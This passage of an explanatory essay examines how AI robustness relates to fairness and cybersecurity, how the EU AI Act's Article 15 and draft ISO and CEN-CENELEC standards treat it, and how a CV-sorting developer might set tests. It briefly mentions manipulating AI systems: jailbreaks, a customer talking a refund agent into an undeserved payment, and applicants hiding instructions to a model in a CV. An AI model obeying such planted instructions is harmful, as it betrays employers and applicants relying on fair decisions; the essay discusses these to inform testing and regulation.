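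*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of experts convened by the European Commission, draws the lines differently. It describes trustworthy AI as a whole as "lawful", "ethical" and "robust", and it also makes technical robustness one of seven requirements. Guidance from PANELFIT lists the four parts of that requirement: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Security and accuracy are therefore parts of robustness, while fairness is a separate requirement.

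Robustness is also less widely shared as a principle than fairness, security or safety. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, searched 100 documents from 29 countries for a set of keywords that included "robust". Fairness, security and safety were among the principles that covered the most countries, but robustness was not. Because the search only counted words, it may have missed documents that express the same idea in another word. Australia's principles, for example, include "reliability", which Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, treat as roughly equivalent to robustness.

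The OECD calls its principles "complementary", but the European Commission, in its summary of the experts' guidelines, acknowledges that tensions may arise between being lawful, ethical and robust. Sanderson and colleagues worry that developers may then prioritize one principle without weighing the effect on the others.

Failures are unlikely to divide neatly among robustness, fairness and security, because the three concern different things. Robustness concerns how a system's behavior changes when conditions change. Fairness concerns how the system's effects differ between people, which can be assessed without any change in conditions. Security concerns failures that someone is trying to cause.

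### Are attacks a matter of robustness or cybersecurity?

Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022), in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity*, take a definition from safety engineering in which cybersecurity is "freedom from adversarial failures" and safety is freedom from accidents or losses. On this definition, extracting patients' records from a model breaches its security even if every diagnosis stays correct, so security covers some failures that robustness doesn't. Robustness also covers errors caused by fog, which involve no adversary. Adversarial examples belong to both, because someone deliberately changes the input and the change makes the model wrong.

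Machine-learning researchers have nearly always treated resistance to adversarial examples as a form of robustness, as the term "robust accuracy" shows. ISO's 2025 draft does the same, classing it as in-domain robustness along with the ability to handle input from a bad microphone. The draft suggests measuring it by the share of inputs a model gets wrong under a fixed maximum perturbation.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of systems that the law classes as high-risk. Its paragraph on cybersecurity lists adversarial examples, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", alongside data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, also gives adversarial attacks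 as an example of cyberattacks.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article's paragraph on robustness as covering failures with unintended causes and its paragraph on cybersecurity as covering attacks. On this reading, what researchers call adversarial robustness legally counts as cybersecurity rather than robustness. A company that reports a robust accuracy of 74% has therefore produced evidence about its system's cybersecurity, but must still show that the system can handle unintended problems such as poor lighting.

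Other writers on the Act seem to disagree. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper that cites Nolte and colleagues on Article 15, describes robustness under that article as a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a catalogue of checks, puts adversarial attacks and drifting data together under "technical robustness and safety", which is the experts' heading from 2019, not the Act's. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists lack of robustness and adversarial inputs as separate risks and traces them to different paragraphs of Article 15. Nolte and colleagues' reading fits the text best, since the Act mentions adversarial examples by name under cybersecurity.

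The cybersecurity paragraph, which the data-protection firm DATUREX (2024) reproduces in full, covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties". The wording doesn't settle whether this includes an airline customer who talks the refund agent into an undeserved payment. The customer is allowed to use the chat, but one could argue that the airline authorised them only to ask for refunds, not to change how the agent decides them.

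The line between cybersecurity and robustness can also depend on motive, even when the model receives the same input. Suppose a sticker on a road sign makes a car misread the sign. The failure is a matter of cybersecurity if a vandal designed the sticker to fool cars, and of robustness if a football fan put it there with no such intent.

It still makes sense to keep the two apart because they need different tests. To measure the errors fans cause, a tester should collect ordinary stickers and count the errors, since fans don't search for the worst possible place to put them. Measuring the errors vandals could cause requires searching for that place, as a vandal would. The finding that resistance to attacks had almost no correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 also supports separate tests, because it means that neither can replace the other.

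The label also affects which rules a company can use to show that it complies. The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a high-risk AI product that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, while accuracy and robustness remain under the AI Act. The risk assessment should then consider adversarial attacks and data poisoning, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 77*. The maker of a high-risk camera system could therefore use the Cyber Resilience Act to show that the system is protected against doctored images, but would have to show under the AI Act that it can cope with fog.

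The label matters even more for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act requires cybersecurity for the most powerful of these models but doesn't require robustness for any of them. If a jailbreak counts as an attack, the developer of a powerful model has to guard against it. But if the same model gives a worse answer because a user innocently reworded a question, no robustness duty applies until somebody builds the model into a high-risk system.

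Splitting the duty also makes it more likely that neither department runs a necessary test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for hiring tools, calls for one numerical threshold for robustness and another for cybersecurity. A company's data scientists might leave attacks to the security team, while the security team concentrates on servers and passwords. The company could then fill in both numbers without checking whether an applicant can hide instructions to the model in a CV.

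### A speech recogniser that passes

Fairness has several definitions too, and Sanderson and colleagues describe two that conflict. Under their version of individual fairness, the fairest model has the lowest error rates for the most people, which amounts to maximising overall accuracy. Under group fairness, the fairest model has similar error rates for every group.

In this fictional example, a speech recogniser is right for 95% of men and 85% of women. If a share $w$ of its users are men, its overall accuracy in per cent is

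$$A(w) = 95w + 85(1-w) = 85 + 10w$$

| Users | Overall accuracy | Change | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% men, 50% women | 90% | none | 10 points |
| 80% men, 20% women | 93% | +3 points | 10 points |
| 20% men, 80% women | 87% | −3 points | 10 points |

With a tolerance of 3 points, the recogniser is robust to any mix between 20% and 80% men. Its largest drop is exactly 3 points, so it would fail under ISO's draft, which requires a drop smaller than the threshold. Throughout that range, the error rate for women is three times the rate for men. When the share of men rises to 80%, the overall score improves, although the recogniser doesn't recognise anyone's speech any better.

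The verdict is correct for overall accuracy, but a woman deciding whether to buy the product would learn more from the worst-group accuracy of 85%.

The two ideas are closer than the example suggests, however. The change in accuracy equals the change in the mix multiplied by the gap between the groups:

$$|A(w) - A(w_0)| = |w - w_0| \times \text{gap}$$

If the claim had to cover every possible mix of users, including a workplace where all of them are women, accuracy could fall below its even-split value by half the gap between men's and women's accuracy. The recogniser would lose 5 points and fail. It would pass only if the gap were 6 points or less, and with a tolerance of zero it would pass only if there were no gap. A strict enough demand for robustness to the mix of users therefore amounts to a demand for equal accuracy. Making the recogniser worse for men, so that it is 85% accurate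 for everybody, would meet both demands without benefiting any woman.

Fairness can itself be the robustness target. Suppose the 10-point gap comes from recordings in a quiet room, and on a noisy street the recogniser is right for 90% of men and 70% of women, a gap of 20 points. A company that measured fairness only in the quiet room would miss the increase, and so would one that measured only how much street noise lowered overall accuracy.

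The draft standard includes both kinds of measurement but treats only one as robustness. A change in the mix of male and female speakers is a robustness concern, whereas comparing accuracy on different parts of the domain to understand the system's performance is "different from robustness" because the purpose is different. The distinction is reasonable for a standard, but both measurements use the same figures, 95% and 85%, so a tester who has them might as well report them.

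Testing a speech system for fairness requires knowing which group each speaker belongs to. For some groups, such as ethnic ones, that information is legally sensitive, so a company may find it easier to test overall accuracy than fairness. The EU's AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

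### When making a model robust makes it less fair

Sanderson and colleagues report that accounting for adversarial attacks can reduce group fairness even when the training data are balanced across classes, and can widen existing differences in accuracy. A small example shows how this can happen without any prejudice in the data.

In a fictional blood test, half the patients are healthy and half are ill. Healthy patients' readings are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0, and ill patients' between 0 and 2. A classifier reports illness when a reading is above a cut-off, and an attacker can shift any reading by up to 0.2.

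| Cut-off | Healthy, no attack | Ill, no attack | Healthy, under attack | Ill, under attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.12 | 100% | 94% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Training for the highest average accuracy under attack would lead to a cut-off of 0.2. Healthy readings are concentrated near the boundary, so raising the cut-off by 0.01 protects another 2% of healthy patients from being misclassified under attack and makes the classifier miss only another 0.5% of ill ones. Average accuracy under attack rises from 75% to 90%, but the share of ill patients the classifier misses also rises, from 0% to 10% without an attack and from 10% to 20% with one.

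Part of the problem comes from the instruction to maximise the average. A developer who instead maximised accuracy for whichever group did worse under attack would choose a cut-off of 0.12, where both groups score 84% under attack. This lowers average robust accuracy by 6 points. It also leaves a 6-point gap between the groups when there is no attack, and no cut-off closes both gaps at once.

The classes in a benchmark usually aren't groups of people, which limits what such results can show about fairness. If adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improves robustness more for trucks than for cats, the difference isn't unfair to anyone. A difference between classes becomes a fairness problem when the label matters to the person who gets it, as a diagnosis does, or when the people in one class mostly belong to one social group. Nolte and colleagues say the relation between robustness and fairness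 is still under debate.

The aims can also conflict even when there is no attack. Often the easiest way to make a system reliable is to restrict its use. Sanderson and colleagues describe a medical system whose developers may have to limit it to one ethnic group because they lack enough good data on the others. This protects the other groups from bad diagnoses but leaves them without the system. Similarly, the speech recogniser's makers could sell it for male voices only and report a steady 95%.

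In other cases, one change serves both aims. Sanderson and colleagues cite work on text classifiers in which robustness to swapping particular words improved individual or group fairness. Suppose a hiring model scores a CV, and a tester changes "he" to "she" throughout. Requiring the score to stay the same is both a robustness requirement, with a gendered word as the modifier, and a basic fairness requirement.

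Robustness and fairness are also connected mathematically. Individual fairness often means that similar people should get similar results. As a formula, this is the Lipschitz condition again, with two people in place of two inputs. For robustness to small changes, distance is measured between pixels or readings, but for fairness somebody has to decide which differences between two applicants are relevant to the job. For example, ten more years of experience should add a lot of distance, while a different pronoun shouldn't add any.

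### Does robustness have an impossibility theorem?

Fairness researchers have proved that some of their definitions can't be satisfied together. The pneumonia classifier from the label-shift example shows why. Two-thirds of its alarms were correct when 10% of patients were ill, and about 95% were correct when half were ill. Suppose these are two groups of patients at one hospital. The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups, which satisfies one definition of fairness, but an alarm is much less likely to be correct for a patient in the group where 10% are ill.

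Let $p$ be the share of a group that is ill, $d$ the share of ill patients the classifier detects, and $v$ the share of its alarms that are correct. The share of healthy patients who get a false alarm must then be

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot d$$

If $d$ and $v$ are the same for both groups but $p$ is different, the false-alarm rates must differ. To make only two-thirds of the second group's alarms correct, as in the first group, while still detecting 90% of its cases, the hospital would have to increase the false-alarm rate among that group's healthy patients from 5% to 45%. Alexandra Chouldechova made this argument in 2016. The only useful exceptions are when the groups have equal rates of illness or the classifier never raises a false alarm.

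Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result in the same year for risk scores. Suppose a score of 30% means that 30% of the patients who get it are ill, in both groups. The average score in a group then equals its share of ill patients, $p$. If ill patients average $a$ and healthy ones average $b$, again in both groups,

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b = p$$

For two different values of $p$ between 0 and 1, this holds only when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which means perfect prediction.

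The two values of $p$ in this algebra can come from one hospital before and during an epidemic, as they originally did, rather than from two groups. For the same reason, a hospital cannot keep its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the share of its alarms that are correct all constant as the disease becomes more common. A theorem of this kind therefore applies to robustness too, at least for that choice of targets and modifier.

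The conflict is much weaker if small differences are tolerated. If 10% of one group and 11% of the other are ill, then 66.7% and 69.0% of alarms are correct, a difference within a 3-point tolerance. The conflict becomes serious only when the groups, or the seasons, differ a good deal. Fairness researchers can relax their definitions in the same way, but they then have to argue about how much inequality is acceptable.

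Tsipras and colleagues' theorem on accuracy under attack similarly rules out achieving two aims together for certain data, under a certain way of counting failures. These results can stop a regulator from demanding the impossible, but none of them shows that people couldn't agree on a robustness target for a particular product.

Most of the remaining questions can be settled, but nobody has settled them yet. For example, no proof shows that 3 points is the right tolerance for the speech recogniser. With a tolerance of 2 points, the claim would hold only for mixes of 30% to 70% men, which might be too narrow for a company that sells to both building sites and maternity wards. The company could reduce the accuracy gap between men and women, report accuracy for each group separately, or warn some of its customers.

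## What European law and technical standards require

The robustness requirement in the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. A rule that covers all of these has to be general, so the Act doesn't specify whether the speech recogniser's tolerance should be 2 points or 3. Technical standards should supply the detail, but so far they have supplied little of it.

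### Article 15

Legal papers don't always number the paragraphs of Article 15 in the same way. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the official text, which has five:

1. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life.
2. The Commission must encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It has to work with others, such as the authorities responsible for measurement.
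3. The instructions for use must state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or around it. Backup and fail-safe plans can count towards this. Developers of systems that go on learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
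5. Systems must resist attacks, including adversarial examples.

None of the five paragraphs contains a metric or threshold for robustness. The second comes closest, but it only requires the Commission to encourage others' work on measurement and sets no deadline.

The first and fourth paragraphs are also hard to reconcile. Suppose a new scanner lowers an X-ray classifier's accuracy by 3 points, and the developer could reduce the loss to 2.5 points by spending another million euros on training data. A loss of 3 points may well be "appropriate", but a classifier that could lose less is not "as resilient as possible", at least if cost doesn't count. Regulators will probably not read that phrase so literally, but a developer can't tell from either wording how far to reduce the loss.

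Paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, so on its own it would let a company withhold its robustness results. Article 13, on transparency, partly prevents this by requiring the instructions to cover the level of robustness against which the company tested the system. However, it mentions metrics only for accuracy.

These duties don't apply yet. They would have started on 2 August 2026 for systems such as CV sorters, but an amending regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In the amending regulation,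 the European Parliament and Council say that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because standards arrived late. The updated copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* confirms that the amendment didn't change the wording of the first two paragraphs.

### What a harmonised standard does

The EU has long regulated products such as toys and machinery by having legislators set general requirements and standards bodies work out how manufacturers can meet them. In May 2023, the Commission gave this task for high-risk AI to two European bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC).

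A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard when the EU's Official Journal cites it. Authorities then presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies do not have to follow the standard, but one that doesn't must show in some other way that its system's robustness is "appropriate", without an agreed measure to use as evidence.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission asked for standards with concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. The standards may include specifications for particular fields. Where they can't cover every purpose, they should at least offer a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

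CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard under the Act, according to the European Parliament. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, so a company could comply with it fully without knowing how far its classifier's accuracy may fall in bad light.

In December 2023 CEN approved for use in Europe the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, whose definition of robustness covers "any circumstances". Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard, but the Parliament's count does not include it. A company that follows it gets no presumption of compliance.

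### ISO's draft, step by step

That report is the first part of a series on the robustness of neural networks, and it surveys the available methods. The second part, ISO (2023), explains how to use mathematical proof. The GuardAI Consortium's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026) screened 886 standards for a project on AI in safety-critical uses and chose these two for in-depth analysis.

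The third part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical testing, the method most companies are likely to use. It is the closest thing yet to a general procedure for testing robustness, but it is a draft, dated December 2025. ISO closed the vote on 28 April 2026, and *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a page on the technology standards tracker StandICT.eu, still listed it as a draft in September.

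The procedure in ISO's draft amounts to filling in the four parts of a robustness claim. A company might, for example, apply it to a pneumonia classifier.

The company first describes the domain, the range of inputs the system is meant for, by setting limits on attributes, such as patients aged 18 to 90 and images from scanners A and B. According to the draft, choosing the attributes is often not straightforward. The company must also record whether it is testing unusual conditions inside the domain, such as a blurred image from scanner A, or conditions outside it, such as images of children.

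Next the company lists the perturbations. Early in a project, the draft recommends working from the top down, for example by dividing a self-driving car's surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions. Later the company can work from the bottom up, by collecting failures from real use and looking for kinds of change that it missed. This partly addresses the problem of unlisted changes, but only after they have caused failures. The company must test each perturbation separately where possible, and then test "meaningful combinations". It decides which combinations are meaningful, and with six perturbations it would have 15 pairs to consider.

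It then specifies how the system should respond and chooses a measure. The draft describes five approaches:

| Approach | What the tester estimates | Use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of accuracy, or of another suitable metric, in changed conditions | Pass or fail |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases that fail after a specific change, such as swapped letters | Pass or fail |
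| Reliability engineering | Probability that the system violates the required property | Pass or fail |
| Separability | Smallest change that would alter the network's decision | Comparing models only |
| Curvature | How simple the geometric shape of the network's outputs is | Comparing models only |

Whether a system passes can depend on which measure the company chooses. When the fictional hospital replaced scanner A with scanner C, accuracy fell by only 3 points, but 11% of the labels changed. If the limit is 4 points for the performance drop or 4% for changed labels, the classifier passes on the first measure and fails on the second. The draft suggests measuring performance drops for conditions outside the domain and using targeted tests for conditions inside it, but it doesn't require either.

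Estimating a probability can take a lot of data. If the company allows one violation in 10,000 cases and samples cases at random, it needs about 30,000 tests without a single violation to be 95% confident that it has met the limit, because

$$(1-0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

The draft therefore points to simulation methods that seek out rare failures, so that testers don't have to wait for them to turn up.

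### A threshold the company sets itself

The last choice is the threshold, which must be set before the test and reflect the task, domain, use, context and existing good practice. If the measured drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. The draft contains no figure for any use, so in practice the company sets its own threshold and has to justify it in its documentation.

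Suppose two companies sell classifiers that both lose 3 points in dim light. One company has set its threshold at 5 points and the other at 2. If both have written down plausible reasons for their thresholds, both have followed the draft correctly, but only the company with the looser threshold can call its product robust.

Fixing the threshold in advance still prevents a company that has just measured a drop of 6 points from claiming that 7 was the limit all along, and an auditor can read the company's justification for the threshold and object to it. But a company that sets no threshold when the project begins can set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". By then its engineers may know roughly how well the system can perform.

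The rule also compares the measured drop with the threshold without requiring a margin of error for sampling. Suppose a tester uses 1,000 images from each of two scanners, taken from different patients, and accuracy falls from 92% to 89%. The margin of error on that 3-point drop is about 2.6 points, so the real drop could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 5.6 points. With a threshold of 4 points, the classifier passes even though the test hasn't ruled out a drop well above the limit. A company could improve a bad system's odds of passing by running a small test, since small tests give more erratic results. The draft does require test data that are representative of the domain, which limits this somewhat.

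After the sale, the company must regularly collect data from actual use and check them against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high. It should also check that moving the network to different hardware, which may do arithmetic less precisely, hasn't made it breach a threshold. These checks would catch a gradual decline in accuracy, but they might have missed the problem in the Thai clinics, where the system rejected images, unless someone had counted those rejections as failures.

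### Two sentences on attacks

The draft gives adversarial attacks much less attention. Its clause on measuring adversarial robustness has two sentences. Under this clause, a tester can compute the share of inputs that the system misclassifies under "a fixed maximum input perturbation" and create the perturbations with methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method or Projected Gradient Descent. The clause also mentions a technique from interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, and leaves its list open with "etc".

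Both named attacks follow the gradient. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes one step, and Projected Gradient Descent takes many small ones, so it usually finds more errors. The clause doesn't recommend one over the other or specify the size of the perturbation, the norm used to measure it or the number of steps.

ISO documents use "shall" for requirements and "can" for possibilities. The clause doesn't contain "shall", so a company that left attacks off its list of perturbations could apparently follow the draft without testing its system against any attacks.

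Research practice is well ahead of this clause, which mentions neither AutoAttack nor adaptive evaluation. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested only made the gradient useless. A company with such a defence could run the attacks named in the clause, get a low error rate, pass its own threshold, and sell a system that a competent attacker would defeat almost every time.

One reason to keep the clause short is that attacks change faster than standards do, so a detailed list would soon be out of date. Another is that Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity, for which CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate standard, prEN 18282. According to StandICT.eu, that standard should provide "objective criteria" for judging protective measures.

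But the clause names two old attacks, and that part will become outdated first. It would stay useful for longer if it required testers to adapt the attack to the defence, or to use Athalye and colleagues' check that accuracy falls to zero when the perturbation size is unlimited. Neither requirement depends on which attack is currently the strongest.

### What happened to the European standard

Even a finished ISO standard would not be harmonised automatically. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI is writing its own series, the AI trustworthiness framework, numbered EN 18229. Draft parts are labelled prEN 18229.

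At first, a single part of the standard, prEN 18229-2, was to cover both accuracy and robustness. DIN, Germany's national standards body, lists 15 May 2025 as the project's start date in its register entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency was still telling companies in a guide to the robustness requirement that prEN 18229-2 would be the foundational standard for assessing both properties (AESIA, 2025).

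By July 2026 this had changed. The Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists Part 2 as "Transparency" and includes no part on robustness. On 4 August 2026, two new projects began in the German register, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. DIN gives no reason for the split. One entry for Part 2, with a draft dated January 2027, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract describes a standard on transparency.

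Work on the robustness part, Part 5, started about sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply. Part 1, on logging, is further along. CEN sent CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) to its members for comment in May 2026. DIN's entry for Part 5 has no abstract, so the part's approach to thresholds isn't public. StandICT.eu describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector", which suggests that the robustness part may be general as well.

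Outsiders find it hard to follow how EU standards for AI are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, addressed this in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Until a standard arrives, companies have to rely on non-binding advice such as the Spanish guide. One example in the guide tests a system that detects false reports. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each with others from a large stock of Spanish words, and checks whether the system's answers remain stable. AESIA considers it especially serious if the system labels a true report as false.

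This is more concrete than anything in Article 15, but it shows how hard it is to write a good test even for one use. In a 200-word report, 5% is ten words. If one of them is "not", or the name of the stolen object, the new report may describe a different event or make no sense, and a good system might be right to change its answer. The test would count the change as a failure, for the same reason that a perfect classifier fails the prediction-change test near a boundary.

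### General standards or one for each field

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that any general standard can do this. They argue that the right test depends on the use, the data and the type of model, and that even "performance" means different things in different products. A filter that selects videos for children should miss some acceptable ones if that keeps harmful ones out. The owner of a shoplifting detector may instead tolerate false alerts so that the system misses few thieves.

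The main evidence is a comparison of two published studies that look very similar. In both, researchers trained neural networks to find disease in medical images.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | Shenzhen Hospital, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen | Shenzhen, and a US collection |
| Change tested | Six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths | A different population |
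| Measures | AUROC before and after, attack success rate | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in assumptions lead to very different evaluations. Image tampering is a plausible threat in a digital pathology laboratory, whereas the tuberculosis model's likely problem is a new population.

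The comparison shows that two competent teams tested similar systems differently, but it is weaker evidence that the systems needed different tests. The kidney researchers also took their training and test images from different institutions, so their model faced a change of source too, and a hospital that bought it would want to know how well it performed on images from a new source. It is also not obvious why an attacker would alter tissue slides but not X-rays. Each team may simply have studied the problem that interested it. A standard for medical imaging could reasonably require both tests.

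ISO's clause on attacks names two, and the kidney study used both, plus four others, including AutoAttack. A company that read only the clause would have had no reason to use the other four.

Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, take the opposing view. In a 2024 report, they recommended a small number of general requirements for all AI systems, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. They also expected the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues reply that this requires standards to be both generic and context-sensitive, which they consider hardly feasible.

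A general standard may be more feasible than they allow, because it can prescribe a procedure instead of a number. ISO's draft, for example, requires every company to define a domain, list perturbations and set a threshold in advance. If both teams followed those steps honestly, the kidney team would list attacks and the tuberculosis team would list new populations. A general standard also covers new products from the first day, whereas the maker of an unusual system could wait years for a specific one.

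Sector standards also face a practical objection, because the joint committee already struggles to find experts for one robustness standard and would not easily staff a dozen. It had 35 standards under development in July 2026, according to the Portail Qualité, and was already late. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated appeal, describes the people working on the framework as "urgently looking for experts" in these two subjects.

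However, a procedure alone doesn't determine whether a system is robust enough. Two laboratories could follow ISO's draft to test the same pneumonia classifier and reach opposite results because they chose different perturbations and thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues note that the EU's checklist for assessing harmonised standards requires the mandatory parts of a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that lets each company set its own threshold might not meet that requirement, though the duty to justify the threshold makes the choice less arbitrary.

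Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards and adding standards for each field, which would list the likely perturbations, their causes and suitable tests. The standards bodies would also maintain a shared repository of good practice, to which companies could contribute methods and experience between official revisions. The Joint Research Centre accepts sector provisions where necessary, so the two sides differ mainly over how often they are necessary. For robustness, Tamponi and colleagues have the stronger case on thresholds and lists of perturbations, because these vary with the use, but much of the testing procedure could be the same everywhere.

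### The case for leaving the number open

A figure in the law would mean very little on its own, which is the best defence of the EU for leaving one out. Suppose Article 15 allowed a maximum drop of 4 points. A company could meet this limit by testing its classifier on images that were only slightly dimmed. To prevent that, the law would also have to specify the perturbations, for exam scoring and surgery as well as X-rays. Legislators would then be writing the technical standards themselves, and correcting a mistake in them would take another amending regulation.

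A limit set for the model alone could also rule out a safe system. Suppose the pneumonia classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 82% on very dark images. It would get 180 of 1,000 such images wrong, and the 10-point drop would far exceed the limit. But if the system recognises 95% of the dark images and passes them to a radiologist, only 50 remain for the classifier, which gets about 9 of them wrong. Article 15 allows for such backup plans, and ISO's draft allows testers to assess how well the system detects unusual inputs. A limit on the classifier's accuracy would rule out this arrangement, even though its main drawback is that it takes up the radiologist's time.

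A fixed limit also gives companies no legal incentive to do better. If the limit were 4 points, a developer that could easily get its drop down to 1 point would not have to. The phrase "as resilient as possible" is vague, but it encourages developers to make their systems more resilient.

These are good arguments against one number for every system, but they don't justify having each company set its threshold without any reference point. An authority that receives a threshold of 4 points and two pages of reasons has nothing to compare it with. Comparisons could develop over time. If a dozen makers of pneumonia classifiers set thresholds between 2 and 4 points for the same change of scanner, a newcomer that wanted 10 would have to explain why. But somebody would have to collect and publish the thresholds. The repository that Tamponi and colleagues propose could do this without making any of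 them legally binding.

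## How developers turn the principle into a test

Until somebody publishes such thresholds, each developer has to work out its own way to test for robustness. Suppose a company sells software that sorts CVs, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, such software usually works in stages. A parser extracts jobs, dates and qualifications from each CV, and a second program turns them into numbers. The system then scores how well each applicant matches the job description and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. In this example, each vacancy attracts 200 applicants, and the system scores them out of 100 and shortlists 20.

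### Five decisions

The company first has to choose what should stay stable. Scores are the easiest thing to compare, but they can mislead. If a new version of the model marks everyone down by 5 points, the shortlist stays the same. But a change of font that moves each score by no more than 2 points could replace up to ten of the 20 people on the shortlist, if the applicants ranked 11th to 30th are all within 2 points of the cut-off. The employer loses nothing if the replacements are just as good, so it might accept a test of the shortlist's average quality. An applicant who loses a place because of a font would want the test to check whether each person keeps their place, and no statement of principle settles whose interest comes first.

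The company then lists the changes. File format should never matter, and discrimination law largely settles what should happen when a tester changes "he" to "she". But if a tester deletes the nursing licence from a nurse's CV, the score should fall. For many changes, the right response depends on the job. Spelling mistakes, for example, are a good reason to mark down a proofreader but not a warehouse worker. The company also has to consider cheating, such as "white-fonting", in which an applicant adds keywords in white text that the software reads but the recruiter doesn't see.

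An average can hide how many people a problem affects. Suppose the company tries ten page layouts, and 3% of shortlisted applicants lose their places under each one. The average is 3% whether the same people lose out every time or different people do each time. Counting everyone who loses their place under at least one layout gives 3% in the first case and 30% in the second.

Choosing the threshold is even harder. If a new layout changes 4% of shortlist places, that is less than one place per vacancy, but over 500 vacancies a year it is 400 people. The word "robust" doesn't imply that 400 is too many. For comparison, the company could give the same CVs to two recruiters and count how often their shortlists differ, but it would still have to decide whether its software should be more consistent than the recruiters.

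Finally, someone has to approve the result. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act provides for two routes, internal control and assessment by an outside body. Hiring software goes through internal control, so the company assesses itself. It can give the decision to the head of the team that built the system, or to someone who would be less affected by a late launch.

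| Decision | A possible choice for the CV system | Does a principle or law settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable | Each applicant's place on the shortlist | No |
| Under which changes | Layout, file format, pronouns, hidden text | Partly: discrimination law covers pronouns, but nothing covers spelling |
| Which measure | Share of applicants who lose their place under at least one of ten layouts | No |
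| Which threshold | 4% | No |
| Who signs off | A manager outside the development team | Partly: the law allows self-assessment, but the company picks the person |

### What practitioners report

Interviews with people who build AI systems suggest that many never reach these decisions. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the Australian government's eight AI principles. "Reliability and safety" came up in 19 of the interviews, more than any other principle. But the interviewees found it hard to know when they had tested enough. One, who worked on autonomous systems, asked, "when do you have a complete assessment really?" Another said that developers can foresee only some of the ways a system will fail. A third said that pushing for accuracy could make a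 model more complex and so more fragile.

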